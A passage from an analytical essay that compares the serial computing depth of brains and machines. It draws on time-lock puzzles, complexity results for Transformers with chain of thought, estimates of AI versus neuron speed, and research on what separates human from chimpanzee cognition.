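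In April 1999, Rivest set a puzzle of this kind for the 35th anniversary of MIT's computer science laboratory. It needed roughly 80 trillion squarings, and he designed it to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, found the answer on 15 April 2019. His computation took three years and three months according to Rivest's slides, or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. He used an ordinary desktop chip and, according to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, only one of its cores. A team using a chip they could rewire for the task finished on 10 May, after two months.

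If we take the shorter figure for Fabrot's time, he did about 780,000 squarings a second and the second team did about 15 million. The second team was about 20 times faster because it sped up each squaring, partly with a new algorithm. Helpers are useful within a squaring, because multiplication is in TC0, but nobody found a way to start the second half of the chain before finishing the first. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the resources needed for a single squaring had fallen much more than he had predicted, but that the challenge of doing 80 trillion of them remained unbroken.

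A large team could also look for the secret primes, because people can divide the work of factoring quite well. Anyone who found the primes could finish with a few thousand multiplications, but the search was infeasible for a number this large. So the number of sequential steps a problem needs can depend on what the solver knows, much as the length of Boolos's proof depended on which concepts were available.

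The evidence that the chain can't be shortened is also weaker than it is for Rule 110. Nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete, so the main reason to believe no shortcut exists is that many capable people have looked for one without success. In 2019, MIT was confident enough to set a new puzzle that, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, should take at least 15 years to solve.

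### Language models with and without a chain of thought

The same theory applies to the Transformers behind today's language models. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once through a fixed number of layers, so its depth, unlike an LSTM's, doesn't grow with the length of the text.

A Transformer can still take more sequential steps if it writes a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that it reads back before answering. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. The model can read the text in 96 sequential steps, but if it writes the text itself, it takes 96 steps for every token, or 3,145,728 in all. This partly explains why Transformers could replace LSTMs, even though they take fewer sequential steps when reading. Taking fewer steps makes them faster to train, and they can still take many when they write.

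In 2024, Li and colleagues showed how to construct, for any circuit with T gates, a Transformer that imitates it with T steps of chain of thought. At each step the model finds the values of the next gate's inputs in the text so far, works out the gate's output and writes it down, because later steps can't use it otherwise. They point out that this fits an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning and did no better than when it answered at once.

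Kolaitis and Sengupta collected the known results in August 2026. For an input of n tokens, they are roughly as follows.

| Length of the chain of thought | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n tokens | Everything that takes about n steps, and nothing that takes more than about n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
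| Unlimited | Everything computable |

These results concern idealised Transformers that store numbers with about log n digits and have no limit on the length of text. The rows don't all assume the same Transformer design. The results describe what a model could do with some setting of its parameters, not what it would learn in training. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, so the difference between the first and third rows is a conjecture.

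Li and colleagues also trained small Transformers on four tasks. One was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. The model did well with a chain of thought, but without one it was right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. But this task is in NC, because helpers can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as they would when adding a list of numbers. If the usual conjectures hold, a fixed number of layers isn't enough for it, but it still needs far fewer sequential steps than there are rearrangements in the series.

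Another of their tasks was repeated squaring with prime divisors below 1,000. They concede that this version doesn't meet the technical conditions for hardness. When the divisor is prime, anyone can use the puzzle maker's shortcut, because there are no secret factors to find. Models without a chain of thought still did badly, so a model's failure to find a shortcut is poor evidence that none exists.

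### Tests on ordinary questions

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested whether depth matters in the standard tests used to compare models. Three small models from 2024 answered up to 800 questions from each of five such tests. They had to answer almost at once in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could reason for up to 2,048 tokens in the other.

| Test | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
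|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 14–40% | 74–94% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 5–32% | 63–87% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 69–82% | 71–84% |
| School science questions (ARC) | 82–95% | 86–95% |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 52–74% | 46–85% |

Kurtulush predicted that reasoning would help with mathematics, and that it would do nothing for factual questions or even make the answers worse. Reasoning did help with mathematics, and it made almost no difference on factual questions. In programming, it raised the largest model's score by 23 points but lowered the smallest model's by 29. The study includes no explanation for the drop.

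On the mathematics tests, reasoning helped more when problems had more steps. On MATH, the largest model's score without reasoning fell from 45.5% for problems with one equation to 15.4% for those with seven or more. With reasoning, it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. The same breakdown for arithmetic shows a steeper fall, but the group with the most steps had only 14 problems. The breakdown for programming seems to contain a mistake, because its figures without reasoning average about 16%, while the same model's overall score is 62%.

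Reasoning still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used versions of the arithmetic problems with different names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain the gap.

A more serious difficulty is that a model that writes more also does more computation in total, so the improvement may not come from the extra depth. Kurtulush accepts that the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of total computation. Liu and colleagues cite a test that gives better evidence. On questions from four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of thought did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

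Both papers classify school arithmetic as P-complete, which seems to misapply the theory. P-completeness describes how the necessary depth grows as problems get longer without limit. The arithmetic problems in GSM8K take only two to eight steps, and the models had between 28 and 64 layers, so a model with suitable parameters might well solve most of them in one pass. The models' failure suggests they hadn't learned to do this, rather than that they lacked the depth.

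The theorem that inspired the study guarantees failure only for prompts of more than about 10^(10^34) tokens, as Kurtulush acknowledges, so it doesn't help here either.

### One long chain or many short ones

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared depth and width more directly. They gave a model a list of the links in two separate networks, a starting point in one of them, and a possible destination in each. The model had to identify the destination in the same network as the starting point.

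They proved that one long chain of thought is enough to solve such problems, as long as its length can grow as a fixed power of the network's size. But a majority vote among many chains of a fixed short length does barely better than a coin toss, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the network's size. The second result assumes, as most theorists believe, that TC0 doesn't contain every problem a computer can solve with very little memory.

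The experiments used networks made of a series of junctions. A short path and a long path led from each junction to the next, and a third path led to a dead end. A model couldn't tell the paths apart without following them. One set of small Transformers was trained to write out a full search, including the wrong turns, another to write only a route to the destination, and a third to write only the shortest route.

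With five stages between start and finish, the models that wrote out a full search always found a valid route. Those that wrote only a route succeeded 11% of the time, and those that wrote only the shortest route never succeeded.

The models trained on shortest routes did about as well as choosing at random at every junction. With d stages, random choices find the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)). An even chance of at least one success therefore takes about 530 independent attempts for five stages and about 545,000 for ten. A full search gets only about ten steps longer with each added stage, so matching one long chain can take exponentially many short ones.

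Three larger open models showed the same pattern. Each needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and with fewer tokens, extra attempts hardly helped. The researchers also took small models that had learned to write routes for three-stage networks and repeatedly retrained them on their own successful answers. After four rounds, the models' success rate had risen from 21% to 92%, and their chains had become longer.

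Mirtaheri and colleagues say that their results apply only to this kind of problem, and that once each chain is long enough, it is better to use extra computation for more attempts than for longer chains.

A more important limit for comparing one mind with many is that the short chains in the experiment fail because each starts from nothing and can't use what the others have found. People in a team can share their results, so the exponential advantage of one long chain over many short ones doesn't carry over to one machine against a team of people. Checking whether two points are connected is in NC, so cooperating helpers can do it without a long chain. As in the treasure hunt, each helper can keep a list of the points within reach and combine it with the lists of the helpers at those points. Each round doubles the length of the routes covered, so after ten rounds they have covered every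 route of up to 1,024 steps.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues claim that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis and expect it to hold for predicting systems like Rule 110, predicting the motion of many interacting objects, making a series of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

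The argument about moving objects relies on the fact that a carefully arranged set of billiard balls can imitate any computer. If someone could always predict where the balls end up without following every collision, they could use the same method to shorten any computation. This is a good argument that some arrangements of balls are hard to predict, but it gives little reason to think the same of the arrangements people usually meet.

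The result for decision problems is stronger. In some of them, even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial, assuming that NC is smaller than P. In experiments where a simulated humanoid learned to move, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. This shows that depth can be worth more than width on a practical task, but a gain from doubling four layers to eight doesn't show that the task needs millions of steps.

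Liu and colleagues also studied diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. They proved that when the output has a fixed size and the underlying network is in TC0 and well trained, even infinitely many steps solve only problems in TC0. They treat this as a weakness, but diffusion models make very convincing pictures, and the results they cite suggest that image quality stops improving after about 300 steps. So making pictures, which once seemed to require considerable skill, may need surprisingly little depth.

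The paper acknowledges several limits to its hypothesis. The hypothesis depends on the unproved assumption that NC is smaller than P. It concerns worst cases, so a parallel method may still handle most cases in practice. An approximate answer may be good enough and need far fewer steps. For problems outside P, the total number of steps is usually a bigger obstacle than the need to do them in sequence. The paper calls for experiments that vary the mix of serial and parallel computation on real tasks.

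Weather forecasting shows how much an approximation can reduce the number of sequential steps. Conventional programs calculate the state of the atmosphere every few simulated minutes, and each state depends on the last. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a neural network that predicts six hours ahead at a time. It needs only 40 steps for a ten-day forecast, and it was more accurate than the leading conventional system on most of the measures they tested.

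### What greater depth makes possible

Greater depth can make a machine superhuman in practice. Suppose a hall full of people could complete one squaring of the MIT puzzle every minute by sharing the multiplication. They would need about 150 million years to finish the chain, and adding more halls of people wouldn't make it faster. The second team's chip finished in two months. The puzzle is a stronger example than tomorrow's weather forecast, because a large enough crowd might be able to do much of the forecast's arithmetic at the same time.

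The machine's advantage here is only speed, since a person who thought fast enough could also finish the chain. But no number of ordinary people can make up for that speed. A faster machine can therefore run some procedures that all of humanity could not, which establishes most of what we must show at this point to support the claim about a larger space of algorithms.

Greater depth can't make a machine superhuman in principle, because the idealised clerk would also finish the same sequence of steps. It also doesn't necessarily give a machine superhuman understanding, since the answer to the puzzle contains no idea that people would find hard to grasp.

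The problems that matter most for intelligence may not need many steps in sequence. Chemists who test ten thousand possible drugs can run most of the tests in parallel, and ten teams can try ten approaches to a proof at once. Other work is harder to divide, such as a long argument in which each lemma suggests the next. Even then, the number of steps the first person took is only an upper limit on the number needed, since mathematicians often find a much shorter proof once they know where the argument leads.

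## How many sequential steps brains and machines take

A person can recognise a face or a spoken word in about half a second. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in "Connectionist Models and Their Properties" (1982) that the brain can fit few steps that depend on one another into that time. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to combine its inputs and respond. If it needs five, only a hundred neurons can respond one after another in half a second, even if billions are active at once. This limit became known as the *hundred-step rule*.

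By contrast, the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were still far less general than people, according to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a later statement of the same approach. Neurons also seem to send each other only a few bits at a time, too little to pass on a complicated idea, so a brain must store most of its knowledge in its connections. Researchers who accepted these limits built networks of many simple units that work in parallel, and today's neural networks descend from those networks.

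The rule seems to have been right about perception. Networks that recognise objects about as well as people do typically have between ten and a few hundred layers. So some of the brain's most impressive abilities need very little serial depth, and if greater depth would produce much better minds, the improvement would have to be in other tasks.

### A billion steps in a brain

Yudkowsky uses the same rule to argue that some processes take too many sequential steps for any brain. He calculated that a 2013 processor could run about 10^14 events in a day, each depending on the one before. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, with a new remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain only about 10^12 remarks. He concludes that no process with a billion sequential steps can happen inside a human brain.

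This is true of a single thought, but not of a lifetime of thinking. At 100 to 200 steps a second, neurons take two to four months to complete a billion steps, and they can complete at least 250 billion in 80 years. A person's thoughts today can depend on something they worked out decades ago.

Reliability seems to be the harder limit. People have to keep checking a long calculation for errors, while processors make so few that most programmers never think about them.

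The comparison also counts very different events as equal steps. Yudkowsky acknowledges that multiplying two numbers is a simple event for a processor. A neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires, so a processor that takes ten million times as many steps a second doesn't think ten million times as fast.

### Ten bits a second

Behaviour gives another measure of the pace of human thought. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information human behaviour carries, in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second.

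They found similar rates in tasks that finger speed does not limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible positions, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Other results ranged from about 5 bits a second for choosing quickly between buttons to 30–50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated a lower capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second for selecting which information to act on.

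These numbers are tiny compared with what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

The main objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what a brain does. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher information rates. Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but their example is about learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to a narrower range of angles, which took only about two bits of information. We can infer little from this about how much information the nervous system uses to keep a person upright.

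Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, attributes the gap to what counts as information. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but the muscle control that moves a finger to the key does not. Jiang adds that people may have a faster inner stream of plans or ideas that never shows in their behaviour, and that nobody has yet measured it.

A more basic problem is that bits don't measure the number of sequential steps. A chess player usually has 30 or 40 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about five bits. If the player thinks for ten minutes first, the rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second, even though the player has done a lot of thinking.

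Zheng and Meister note that people facing two tasks at once consistently delay the second, and that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. So deliberate thought seems to be both slow and limited to one line of thought at a time, even though the brain as a whole is extremely parallel. A machine could improve on it by taking more steps in sequence or by following many lines of thought at once.

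It is also possible that the brain's pace has little to do with thinking. Jiang notes that as mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the frequencies of their brain rhythms hardly changed. One explanation, which Jiang takes from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, is that commands to the muscles have to arrive at the speed muscles work, and muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals. If that is right, our brains run at a pace that suits our bodies, and a mind without muscles would not need to keep to it. This is still speculative, and even if true, it would not make neurons any faster.

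### The claim that machines could think 10,000 times faster

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make a more specific comparison in the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They note that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that imitating one firing takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. At a billion operations a second, a machine could imitate a million firings in a row each second, compared with a neuron's hundred, so it could think 10,000 times faster than a brain.

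This calculation needs several assumptions:

- Somebody knows which computations in the brain matter for thinking.
- The machine has enough hardware to do at the same time everything that the brain does at the same time.
- A thousand operations in sequence are enough for one firing.
- Results reach the next part of the machine quickly enough that it rarely has to wait.

Critics mostly attacked the third assumption. They thought a thousand operations were far too few, because a neuron has about a thousand connections, each needing at least one multiplication, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains roughly 20,000 transistors. But this objection confuses total work with the number of sequential steps. The multiplications can all happen at once, and adding up the results in pairs takes only ten rounds. If a multiplication takes about eight clock cycles and "operation" means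 one cycle, a thousand operations are enough for about 125 multiplications in a row. One of the critics later withdrew his objection for similar reasons.

In "Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks" (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. The networks needed between five and eight layers. A neuron is therefore more complicated than a unit in a language model, but a thousand sequential operations still seem like plenty.

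Another critic checked the claim against the speed of a real chip. He imagined 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, and treated one round of firing as multiplying two 7,000-by-7,000 grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, takes about a millisecond to do this, which is only ten times faster than neurons that fire every ten milliseconds. However, one round of firing requires multiplying one grid by a single list of 7,000 numbers, which is 7,000 times less work. The chip would then spend most of its time fetching the 49 million connection strengths from memory. If each takes up two bytes, fetching them all takes about 30 microseconds, so the chip would be roughly 300 times faster than the neurons.

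The corrected result is still far below 10,000, because memory access slows real chips down. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are describing what modern transistors make possible. Their claim seems reasonable in that sense, but it doesn't describe how fast any existing AI thinks.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, a researcher who studies trends in AI, looked at existing AIs in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from early 2024. He worked upwards from the clock of an A100, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100:

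1. The clock ticks about once every nanosecond, a billionth of a second.
2. Fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory on the chip and 200 to 350 from the next nearest.
3. Because of such delays, even a small matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.
4. A large language model has about 100 layers with at least two matrix multiplications each, and every one has to wait for the one before. That makes 200 in a row for each token.
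5. 200 times 100 microseconds is 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second.

A chip can generate many answers at once at this speed, but it can't generate any single answer faster, because each token depends on the ones before it. Erdil noted that 50 tokens a second is fairly close to human reading speed.

His figures imply 10,000 dependent multiplications a second. These multiplications are a much better comparison with neurons than clock ticks are, because a step in either a model or a brain updates a whole layer of units, each of which combines thousands of inputs. On this count, a language model in 2024 took 50 to 100 times as many steps a second as a brain. If one neuron is equivalent to five to eight layers, as in Beniaguev's experiment, the advantage falls to between 6 and 20 times.

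The model also scores higher than a person on Zheng and Meister's measure. A token is about four characters of English, so 50 tokens carry about 200 bits, 20 times what an expert typist produces in a second.

Erdil nevertheless saw "no meaningful sense" in which such models thought faster than people. By his estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, while a model needs 10^11 to 10^12 for each token, so a brain has enough capacity for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But a brain could not run such a model that fast, because even 1,000 tokens a second would require 200,000 sequential steps a second, about a thousand times more than neurons can manage. The estimate shows that a brain does more work at once, but the model can still take more steps in a row.

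His point about quality is harder to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but anyone with a difficult task would have said that GPT-4 was the faster thinker. A calculator does arithmetic much faster than either, and nobody concludes that it thinks faster. Speeds are comparable only when both sides can do the same task about equally well, and in 2024 models still couldn't do many of the tasks that people could.

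### Faster models

The limit of 50 tokens a second was largely due to cost. It assumes that the model's operator wants every multiplication to use the chip efficiently. By Erdil's figures, the 200 multiplications for each token take 4.5 microseconds each, or 0.9 milliseconds in total. That would allow about 1,100 tokens a second if the work were split finely enough and the operator were willing to leave most of the hardware idle.

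Services have since reached such speeds. In November 2024, the chipmaker Cerebras reported 969 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 126 layers. In May 2025, it reported more than 2,500 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 48 layers. By Erdil's method, both come to about 240,000 sequential multiplications per second. Maverick generated tokens more than twice as fast with about the same number of sequential steps per second because each token passed through fewer layers.

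Even 240,000 may be too high. Some services use a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check them all in one pass, which produces more tokens from the same number of steps.

| | Sequential steps a second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Person with pencil and paper | 1 | 32 years without a break |
| Neurons | 100 to 200 | 2 to 4 months |
| Language model at 50 tokens a second | 10,000 | 28 hours |
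| Fast services of 2024 and 2025 | up to 240,000 | a little over an hour |
| One processor core at two gigahertz | 2 billion | half a second |

Each row of the table counts a different kind of step, so the comparison is rough. Still, a chain of thought of 32,768 tokens, the length in Liu and colleagues' example, requires about 6.5 million sequential multiplications by Erdil's count. A model takes 11 minutes to write it at 50 tokens a second and about half a minute at 969. Neurons would need 9 to 18 hours to take as many sequential steps.

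The fast services have a serial speed advantage over neurons of roughly 1,200 to 2,400 times, or 150 to 480 times if each neuron counts as five to eight layers. Both ranges are well below 10,000 times, but the gap is still too large for people to close by trying harder. The services still fetch and combine numbers in much the same way as Erdil's A100 did, so their current advantage is unlikely to be the limit.

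### Distance and energy

Processors have stopped getting much faster at running steps in sequence. Yudkowsky noted that a 2008 processor could run almost as many sequential steps per second as a 2013 one, and clock speeds have risen only modestly since. Chipmakers have instead used their extra transistors to run more operations in parallel.

In the discussion below Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit, so that no multiplication has to wait for a free circuit. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. He thought such a machine could run about a million times faster than a brain.

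Erdil answered that distance would prevent this. With 10^15 circuits, enough for a high estimate of the connections in a brain, the silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so if a signal had to cross the machine at each step, the machine could take at most 300,000 steps a second. The engineer replied that designers would spread the circuits over thousands of chips, with neighbouring chips handling the same layer. This lets the machine work on many inputs at once, but Erdil pointed out that each layer still has to wait for the results of the one before.

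Erdil's answer is a strong objection to a millionfold speed-up. But even a machine the size of a small town could take 300,000 steps a second, at least 1,500 times as many as neurons take. Designers could also make the machine smaller by having each circuit serve many connections in turn, which shortens the distances signals travel but makes each step take longer. The best size is somewhere in between, though nobody in the discussion calculated it.

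Energy is less of an obstacle to running one fast mind than to running many. The H100 draws 700 watts and performs about as many operations a second as Erdil attributes to the brain, which uses 20 watts. If the two were equivalent, running one mind 10,000 times faster would take about seven megawatts, which a modest data centre can supply. The same electricity could instead run 10,000 minds at normal speed, so whoever pays for it has to decide whether the work needs more sequential steps or more work done in parallel.

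Another participant in the discussion compared the power density of brains and chips. A brain releases about 0.01 watts of heat per cubic centimetre and a desktop processor about 1,000, so he expected that any silicon version of the brain's computations could run many times faster. The comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because it counts only the processor, which is about a millimetre thick, and not the much larger block of metal and fans that cools it. Still, brains seem to run far below the speed that heat alone would allow, although a faster brain would also need faster parts.

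### Did evolution miss methods that need many steps?

Cannell, who doubts that minds much better than ours are easy to find, thinks long chains of steps are usually a poor use of hardware. Moving a number across a chip takes energy in proportion to the distance. A processor built for long chains keeps fetching numbers from distant memory, while a brain stores each connection's strength where it is used. The processor also gains little speed, since its clock is not much faster than a graphics chip's. In his view, brains evolved to do many steps in parallel and few in sequence because that was efficient.

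A commenter on Cannell's essay about the brain's efficiency suggested a different reason. A method of processing images could need far fewer operations in total, but a thousand of them in sequence for every image. Such a method could not have evolved, because an animal that took five seconds to see a leopard would not survive. AI researchers might have missed it too, since they borrowed so much from brains.

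The same commenter gave an example in which extra steps save memory. If a chip must find the sine of an angle within two clock cycles, it almost has to look the answer up in a giant table. With ten cycles, it can first reduce the angle to an equivalent one between 0 and 360 degrees and then use a much smaller table. With 200 cycles, it can calculate the answer with almost no table. So a brain might be full of the equivalent of giant tables because it has no time to calculate.

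Cannell agreed that evolution had strongly favoured shallow circuits to avoid delay, and that this might sometimes conflict with saving energy. But he thought that the energy needed to move data usually favours parallel designs.

We can't settle this by looking at the brain's design, because we would expect the same shallow circuits whether they are the best way to think or just the best that slow neurons allow. The commenter found it plausible that processing images doesn't need a thousand steps in sequence, but was less sure about reasoning and planning. The success of chains of thought in mathematics only weakly supports his suggestion, because the steps that models write down mostly resemble the ones people write down.

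He also imagined an AI with a large parallel processor and a small, fast serial one beside it. Something like this already exists, since a language model can write a program and run it on an ordinary processor, though a person with a laptop can do the same.

### Depth that people borrow

People have used tools to extend their serial depth for thousands of years. Someone multiplying two long numbers in their head soon loses track, but can carry on for hundreds of steps on paper. A computer program that a scientist leaves running overnight executes tens of trillions of sequential steps, regardless of who or what started it.

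So machines have no advantage in depth when someone can write out the whole procedure beforehand, as in weather forecasting, repeated squaring and much of engineering. The answers are as useful to people as they would be to an AI.

Using a computer to run long serial calculations helps people less when each next step depends on a judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a rule. Suppose a researcher is designing a molecule over 10,000 rounds. In each round, a computer runs a calculation that takes a millisecond, and the researcher uses the result to decide what to try next. If each decision takes five seconds, the researcher must concentrate for about 14 hours without a break, and the calculations add only ten seconds.

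Suppose a language model can make these decisions equally well by writing 100 tokens for each. It would take about five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second, or about 17 minutes at 969 tokens a second, making it between 2.5 and 48 times faster than the person. This advantage depends almost entirely on how quickly the model can make a good decision. The billions of steps a second inside the processor hardly matter, because the person and the model have the same processor to use.

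These numbers are only an illustration, and the advantage would disappear if the model needed 10,000 tokens to decide as well as the person does in five seconds. It would also shrink if the person could explain the decisions well enough to program them, as people often have once they understood a task. For tasks where they can't, the person could hand the decisions to the model, but then the model would be doing the thinking as well as providing the extra sequential steps.

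## What differences between species and between people show

Counting steps doesn't measure how much better each step could be. People who expect machines to think better, not just for longer, often argue by comparison with animals. A chimpanzee's brain has the same main parts as ours, yet no chimpanzee will ever learn algebra. Perhaps a superintelligence could surpass us in the same way that we surpass chimpanzees.

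Comparing humans with other primates shows that fairly similar brains can differ enormously in what they achieve, but it doesn't show that another such gap is possible above us. We look highly intelligent next to other primates, but *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* points out that we could also judge ourselves on a scale from zero to whatever is physically possible. Nobody knows where we would fall on that scale. Whether another gap is possible depends partly on what caused the one between us and other primates, which Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe as "poorly understood". The main causes researchers have suggested are better algorithms, more capacity, and culture that builds up over generations.

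### Better algorithms

Yudkowsky thinks most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic". He says our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though other writers say three. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly when the change brings a strong advantage. He argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. Bostrom adds that elephants and whales have bigger brains than we do, and that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have mental abilities that no other animal has.

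Yudkowsky argues that better algorithms also made big brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If improvements had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with fewer neurons, their brains should have shrunk to save food. Instead they grew, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used. He also concludes that large gains in intelligence don't always need exponentially more hardware, since brains grew only about fourfold over five million years.

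Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, as Yudkowsky accepts. He explains the similarity by saying that complicated machinery has to evolve one part at a time, and that only a few hundred thousand generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. So any better algorithms in human brains would have to come from many small adjustments to an old design, and nobody has shown which adjustments mattered.

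Evolution may also have been slow for a reason unrelated to algorithms. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limits the number of neurons in other apes and that our ancestors may have overcome this limit. Such a shortage could have made bigger brains take millions of years to evolve, even if size was all that mattered for intelligence.

### More neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she called the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

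An elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's, but its cortex has only about a third as many neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, of which 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The cortex had 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. However, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. They used a different counting method, but if their estimate is even roughly right, the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain differences in intelligence between species.

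Growing so many neurons may not take much genetic change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on small pieces of laboratory-grown brain tissue, in which one phase of division in the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. Small changes in the timing of growth might therefore account for much of the difference in brain size.

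There is some evidence that the proportions changed too. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. These figures come from the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. But more recent research suggests that the human prefrontal cortex is mostly just larger, according to *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024).

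### How a little more memory could change the kind of thinking

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that people differ from other apes mainly in how much information they can store and pass between parts of the brain. They cite experiments in which an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food by tipping over the odd one out. The animal has to learn a rule, because no particular object is always correct.

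| Learner | Trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Chimpanzees can learn the rule, but they need about eleven times as many trials as young children, which fits a difference in degree. However, a three-year-old already speaks and has spent years with adults who sort and name things, so the experiment can't show whether children learn faster because of their brains or their upbringing.

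A difference in degree can still have abrupt effects. To notice that ABAB repeats, a learner has to remember four letters, since AB and ABA show no repetition yet. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to look for the shortest rule that could generate each of many sequences. A rule longer than the sequence is no use, because a learner could just memorise the sequence. They found that learners who could remember fewer than four or five items would discover very few useful rules, even if they reasoned perfectly. Analogies also need four items, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

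Chimpanzees sometimes remember more than four items, which is awkward for this explanation. In one experiment, they spent a year practising, at 200 trials a week, touching in the right order the places where numerals had briefly appeared on a screen. When researchers then flashed six numerals very briefly, the chimpanzees were right 65% of the time, compared with 80% for people. With five numerals, they were generally within the human range. If room for four items were enough for analogies, these chimpanzees should have had enough room.

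Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that chimpanzees do much worse on most other memory tests. When turning over cards to find matching pairs, chimpanzees struggle to keep track of even four cards, while people can track more than twelve. Perhaps apes can hold several items briefly but can't keep them long enough to combine them. This explanation is plausible, but it makes "capacity" cover several different abilities, so the theory is harder to test. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that measuring capacity directly is difficult.

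### Culture that accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks we give individual brains too much credit. He argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations (Harvard Magazine, *What Makes Humans Smart?*, 2023). *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) quotes his remark that we stand on "a very large pyramid of hobbits" rather than on the shoulders of giants.

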